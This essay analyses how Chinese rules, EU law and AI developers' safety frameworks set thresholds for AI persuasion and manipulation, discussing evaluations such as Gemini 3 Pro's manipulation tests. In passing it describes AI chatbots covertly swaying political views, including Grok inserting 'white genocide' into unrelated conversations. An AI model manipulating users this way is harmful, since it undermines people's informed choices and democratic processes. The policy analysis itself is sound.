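In one example, a rumour spread after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident that iodised salt protected people from radiation, and shoppers in China rushed to buy it. Censors removed many posts about the rush even though it had nothing to do with criticism of the state, probably because it showed that people outside the government could get large numbers of people to act.

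This research helps explain why regulators would put forums, messaging groups and growing numbers of users in one category. It is only indirect evidence about the AI rules, because the posts date from 2011 and the censors removed text people had written for one another. The national standard also differs from the pattern the researchers found. It counts harm to the national image as a risk, so a model can fail for writing criticism that could not lead to collective action.

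The regulators had aims besides political control in 2023. Their final rules exempted research and products not offered to the public, although scholars had expected few changes to the strict April draft because they thought the regulator was concerned almost entirely with security (Brussee, 2026, *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*). Zou and Zhang add that the final version dropped a requirement for providers to retrain a model within three months of discovering unlawful content.

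These changes made it easier for companies to build AI, but they weaken the criticism only slightly. They mostly concern which companies must comply and what they must do, and Brussee concludes that the consultation did not fundamentally change the system's priorities. A government can want a strong AI industry and still insist that its public chatbots never help people organise against it.

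## Thresholds in European law and in developers' safety policies

European law bans certain manipulative techniques, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risks they create, and places similar duties on online services with very large audiences. It has no category like China's "social mobilization capability", and none of these rules limits how persuasive a model may be. The EU leaves that question largely to developers, so their own safety policies are unusually important.

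### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies only if that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

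Political persuasion would rarely meet these conditions. If a company secretly told its assistant to argue for one candidate, a regulator might well call that deceptive, but would still have to show how changing someone's vote significantly harms that person. *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), a position paper from the pro-democracy organisation European Partnership for Democracy, argues that the requirements to demonstrate significant harm and a direct causal link are very strict, and that the Commission's guidelines do little to clarify them.

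An experiment could supply part of the causal evidence. If 50 percent of the assistant's users voted for the candidate, compared with 40 percent of a randomly assigned control group, the assistant would have produced a net gain of one vote for every ten users. But nobody could tell which voters had changed their minds, so the result would be weak evidence that any particular person was harmed. The ban also covers harm to groups, which an experiment like this could show more convincingly.

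The Act separately classifies an AI system as high-risk if its intended purpose is to influence elections or voting, unless voters never see its output directly. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot can plausibly say that influencing elections is not an intended use.

### Duties for the most advanced models

The second route covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can add models trained with less, for example because they have many users. Developers of these models must test them, and assess and reduce the risks they pose to the EU as a whole.

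Training computation is relatively easy to estimate, but it is a poor guide to persuasiveness. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, post-training also made a large difference, and even Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B shifted opinions by about 6 points. A common rule of thumb for the computation used in training is:

**operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training data**

Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Training it took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the threshold.

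The threshold may also cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years and suggested that the Commission consider thresholds based partly on capability.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

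In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that gives developers one way to meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition emphasises extended conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

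Unlike Article 5, this definition does not require proof of significant harm, and a change of belief can be enough. But it does require that the people affected be a large population or an important decision-maker. To assess the whole risk, a developer therefore has to consider how a chatbot would reach such people, as well as whether it changes minds in a survey.

Before releasing a model, a signatory has to:

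- describe scenarios in which the risk could cause harm;
- test the model with methods that are at least state of the art;
- estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be;
- compare the result with its own risk tiers, leaving a safety margin;
- report its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

The estimate of harm can be a number or a word such as "moderate". After release, the signatory must monitor the model. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an approved one. The evaluators must be able to test the version with the fewest safeguards, which matters because a model's refusals can hide how persuasive it is.

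Each signatory makes the most important choice, which is how to define its tiers. The tiers must be measurable, describe the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory must use tiers for harmful manipulation, but it can use different criteria for other risks if tiers do not suit them.

The Code requires tiers to be measurable but gives no unit or number. One company could set its tier at a 5-point shift in opinion and another at 30 points, and both could argue they had complied. The rule about an unreached tier ensures that there is always another warning level ahead, but it does not stop a company that has passed its highest tier from adding a new one above it.

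The Code's treatment of reach is also awkward for this subject, because it lists the number of users as a source of risk but requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. An average model with 100 million users could move public opinion more than the most persuasive model with 100,000.

### Scenarios, enforcement and criticism

Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where the Commission discusses the Code with the companies that signed it. Participants discussed how to write realistic manipulation scenarios for chatbots, other companies' applications, and AI agents. They also considered combining companies' forecasts of when future models will pass the highest tier reached so far. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and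 harmful manipulation* also lists widely distributed AI-generated content as a setting and says the methods should be refined further.

A company could reach very different conclusions about the same model depending on which scenario it tests. In their eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues found that an open conversation about basic income had about ten times the effect of covert remarks by an everyday assistant. Widely distributed content needs a separate test, because its effect depends on how many people see it and on whether they think others agree.

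The duties for advanced models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, evaluate models, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have announced any penalty over harmful manipulation in its first four months of enforcement, but that is too short a time to judge how strictly it will interpret the Code.

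Critics say the Code is too vague about democracy to be enforced well. The European Partnership for Democracy welcomed its references to democratic processes and harmful manipulation but wanted a separate category for civic discourse and elections. It listed threats such as synthetic phone calls that discourage people from voting, forged election records, and smear campaigns against civil society groups.

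The assessments would be easier to compare if the threats were defined more specifically. Evaluators can test whether a model discourages turnout by counting who votes, but almost any measure could serve as a test for "undermining democratic processes". But a list of specific threats would not settle how large an effect is too large, and a model that passed every test on the list could still shift opinion in a way no one had listed.

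European Partnership for Democracy also objects that companies can decline to sign the Code without consequence, as Meta did. The Code itself imposes no consequence, but the AI Act still binds a company that does not sign, and the company must show another adequate way of complying. The public does lose a common set of commitments to check that company against.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

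The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, bases its threshold on audience size. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, has extra duties once the Commission designates it. China's threshold for companion chatbots is far lower, at roughly one person in 14,000.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a Very Large Online Search Engine, the first AI chatbot it had designated (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* puts the average monthly audience of ChatGPT's search function at about 159.1 million. That is three and a half times the threshold and equivalent to more than a third of the EU's population. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns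 search engine designation in the EU*, the Commission treats ChatGPT as a search engine because the chatbot answers users' questions, including by searching the web.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the new duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks that the service and its algorithms create. The law lists negative effects on civic discourse and elections among these risks, so it already includes the category the European Partnership for Democracy wanted in the Code. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

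These duties apply to the service, so they can cover risks that a test of the model before release would miss. For example, changing ChatGPT's instructions or how it selects sources could affect elections even if the underlying model stayed the same. The law also lets approved researchers request data from designated services to study these risks. They could then measure how often people discuss an election with ChatGPT, instead of relying on surveys or conversations shared by volunteers.

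Like China's threshold for companion chatbots, the DSA's threshold applies regardless of how often a service discusses politics. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that many questions about how the law fits chatbots will be answered only as the Commission supervises ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's persuasion levels

Developers have tried to describe the dangerous ability itself. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four serious risks and rated each from low to critical. The top three levels for persuasion were:

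| Level | How persuasive the model's content is |
|---|---|
| Medium | "comparable persuasive effectiveness to typical human written content" |
| High | Comparable to a country-wide "change agent", such as a prominent politician |
| Critical | Strong enough to make almost anyone "take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest" |

OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. The company rated both o1 and GPT-4.5 as medium.

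Researchers can test the medium level fairly well in an experiment by comparing how texts by a model and by ordinary writers affect people. The high level is much harder to test, because a prominent politician persuades partly through fame, trust and access to television, none of which a model has in a survey. A chatbot could beat every politician in a typed debate and still be far less able to change public opinion across a country.

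Testing for the critical level would require an experiment that got people to act against their own interests, which an ethics committee should not approve if the harm were real. "Almost anyone" is also a very demanding standard. The best strategy in the British petition experiments increased signing by 23.7 percentage points, and those petitions supported causes that many participants already liked.

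In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework and stopped tracking persuasion. Under the new criteria, a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

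The change removed a possible obstacle to release. AI has since beaten champion debaters in typed conversation, and under the old framework OpenAI would have had to decide whether that warranted a high rating. In Europe, the company still has to assess harmful manipulation and set measurable risk tiers for it, because it signed the Code of Practice in 2025.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability level

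Five months after OpenAI's decision, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be likely to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", where "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

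Comparing a model with a baseline of no generative AI can reveal a large total increase in persuasiveness that comparisons with the previous model could miss if each release added only a little. But the company also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a release is acceptable. If a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, another release may add little risk. That reasoning is sensible for a single company, but if every company follows it, nobody takes responsibility for the combined effect.

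Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below the critical level so that it knows when a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company analyses the risk and decides how to respond. It can raise the threshold if it judges the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several changes in the new version but says the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

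The framework treats manipulation as misuse by outsiders. It says that background checks and access restrictions adequately address misuse by employees, and it does not discuss a decision by the company itself to promote a political view. This omission matters for public opinion, as was shown in May 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok raised "white genocide" in unrelated conversations.

### What Google DeepMind's tests found

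Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the test behind one release decision. Of 610 British participants, 421 talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade and could use manipulative techniques, and 189 read cards with arguments. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than the cards on most measures but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level and was not near the alert thresholds, but the report gives no number for those thresholds.

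Readers therefore can't check the conclusion. The results are also imprecise, because the difference between groups of 421 and 189 people has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points when about half of each group takes an action. Failing to find a difference from an earlier model is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. This result reflects how willing the model was to write such replies, not how persuasive it can be.

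The larger study by Akbulut and colleagues used the same approach with 10,101 people in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health. After the conversation, participants could act on their views. In the policy experiments, they could offer to sign a petition or donate part of a bonus. In the finance experiments, they could invest a bonus or ask for an adviser. In the health experiments, they could give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The organisations, investments and supplements were fictional, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

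| Subject | Effect on beliefs, compared with cards | Effect on behaviour, compared with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Larger | More people willing to sign, no clear difference in donations |
| Finance | Larger | More people invested the bonus, no clear difference in requests for an adviser |
| Health | Mixed, and in one case smaller | No clear difference |

The weak health results may be partly due to the cards used for comparison. These cards presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group, and they seem to have persuaded people more than the cards in the other experiments did. A threshold based on the gap between a chatbot and written material can therefore depend on how persuasive the written material is.

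The study reports its main results as odds ratios, which are harder to relate to a word like "substantially" than differences in percentage points. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40 percent of card readers and 50 percent of chatbot users offered to sign, the odds would be 0.67 and 1, and the odds ratio would be 1.5. If the figures were 1 percent and 1.5 percent, the ratio would be almost the same, but only one more person in 200 would have offered to sign after using the chatbot.

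The researchers could not ethically cause real harm, so the study measured outcomes well below "severe scale". In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) also cautions that behaviour in a controlled experiment does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. She says that the company is looking for ethical ways to study deeply held beliefs, and that it plans to test audio, video, images and AI agents.

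Gemini 3 Pro is no longer a good guide to Google's current models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists many newer ones, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is dated October 2026. The critical level refers to specific contexts, and performance in one context did not predict performance in another, so a newer model would need tests in each context.

### Other developers' policies

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a risk framework in 2025 that sets two kinds of threshold. Yellow lines are "early warning indicators" and red lines are "intolerable thresholds". Crossing a yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, while crossing a red line means suspending development or release.

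In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory applied the framework and placed most of the models it tested in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, citing their "effective influence on humans", and none in the red zone. It counted a significant shift of opinion as success, so an ordinary persuasion experiment can provide relevant evidence. But because most of the tested models are already in the yellow zone, that rating no longer helps identify the unusually dangerous ones.

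Anthropic also has risk thresholds for harmful manipulation, but its inconclusive result for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that a threshold is useful only if testing can establish whether a model has crossed it. An alarming score should at least have led to a harder test, ideally with human participants.

xAI signed only the safety and security part of the Code. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities the company assesses under its own safety framework, next to cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. Meta's Frontier AI Framework from February 2025 covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons but set no threshold for persuasion. The Code may help explain the difference, since a signatory has to assess manipulation whether or not it considers the risk serious.

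### Could an experiment show that a line had been crossed?

A threshold for persuasion is testable if it specifies an outcome, the people affected, a baseline for comparison and a number. None of the main European and company thresholds specifies all four.

| Threshold | Outcome | People | Baseline | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | A distorted decision that causes significant harm | A person or group | The decision they would otherwise have made | None |
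| AI Act, advanced models | None | None | None | 10²⁵ operations |
| Digital Services Act | None | Users in the EU | None | 45 million a month |
| Code of Practice | Distorted beliefs or behaviour | Large populations or important decision-makers | Left to the company | Left to the company |
| OpenAI's former high level | Persuasive effect | Not specified | A country-wide "change agent" | None |
| OpenAI's former critical level | Action against one's own interest | Almost anyone | None | None |
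| Google DeepMind | Changed beliefs and behaviour, and severe harm | People in high-stakes contexts | No generative AI | None |

Neither of the two numerical thresholds measures persuasion. They work well for deciding whom to regulate because regulators can apply them without an experiment, but they do not help determine whether a model is dangerous.

Experiments can provide evidence on the first half of Google DeepMind's threshold by showing that a model changes beliefs and behaviour more than a method without AI does. They cannot directly show severe harm, so evaluators have to estimate it from the measured effect, the number of people the model could reach, and how long the effect lasts. This is a reasonable way to judge risk, but two careful experts could use the same experiment and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

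A testable alternative might be: "In a randomised trial with adults from the general public, one conversation with the model, without safeguards, raises support for a policy by at least 10 percentage points more than one conversation with a professional canvasser, measured a month later." Researchers can't determine scientifically whether 10 is the right number, because that depends on how much persuasion a society is willing to accept. But once a company publishes the number, outsiders can check whether its model reaches the threshold.

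The threshold would also need a rule for uncertain results. If support is near 50 percent and the measured difference is 7 points, the 95 percent confidence interval with 1,000 people in each group runs from about 3 to 11 points. A company that acts only when the effect is clearly above 10 points would do nothing, while one that acts unless the effect is clearly below 10 would add safeguards. With 5,000 people in each group, the interval would narrow to about 5 to 9 points, and neither company would need to act.

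If a company must apply safeguards only when a model's measured effect is clearly above the threshold, it has an incentive to run small experiments, because a test with few people will rarely find such an effect. If it must apply safeguards unless it can rule out an effect that large, it has a reason to test more people. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro report already states a version of the second rule, saying that the company applies safeguards if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level. For manipulation, the rule would be more convincing if the company published the size of the effect it had to rule out.

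### Should developers track persuasion?

Several good arguments support OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion. The danger depends heavily on distribution, which a test of the model cannot measure, and most influence operations that companies have exposed failed to reach a large audience. Society also has more time to respond than it would after a cyber attack. Google DeepMind similarly cites the slower pace of harm and the possibility of social defences as reasons for not recommending stricter security at its manipulation level.

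Persuasion is also useful and often legitimate. A model that explains evidence clearly will change minds, and so will one that helps a charity raise money or a patient stop smoking. A developer that held back every persuasive model would also hold back much of the ability that makes models good at teaching and writing. Rules against deceptive campaigns and fake accounts address the harmful uses more directly.

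These measures leave two gaps. Account bans work against people who misuse a model, but not against an assistant that sways ordinary users by itself, because there is no abusive account to find. They also do not stop a company from using its own assistant for political ends. Testing persuasive ability would not prevent that either, but regulators would learn from it how much influence the company could have.

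Limited distribution is a weaker reason to ignore a model's persuasive ability when the developer already has an enormous audience. In the eight-week experiment, the best estimate of the shift in support was 1 percentage point. If a hidden instruction had the same effect on 159 million users, about 1.6 million people would change sides, though that estimate is very uncertain. Even so, a modest increase in persuasiveness matters far more in a product with that many users than in an influence operation with 200 followers.

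Researchers can also measure persuasion. They have compared models with advertisements, canvassers and debaters in randomised trials with thousands of people. These trials provide more direct evidence than developers usually have about biological weapons, where a realistic experiment would be far too dangerous. But it is difficult to estimate harm across a whole society from a measured effect.

Harm that develops slowly can still be irreversible. Even if a country corrects a false belief over several years, it rarely reruns an election that the belief influenced. OpenAI's criteria cover such harm in principle, because a risk that develops gradually can qualify if it is impossible to remedy. Persuasion that changes the outcome of a close vote would seem to meet that condition, although the chance of one model doing this depends on its reach and on what the other side does.

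The case for continuing to measure persuasion is therefore stronger than the case for blocking a model's release at a particular score. A developer could respond to a high score with safeguards that match the risk, such as independent checks on an assistant's hidden instructions, closer monitoring before elections, or limits on automated political messaging. It would still need the score to decide when those safeguards were justified.
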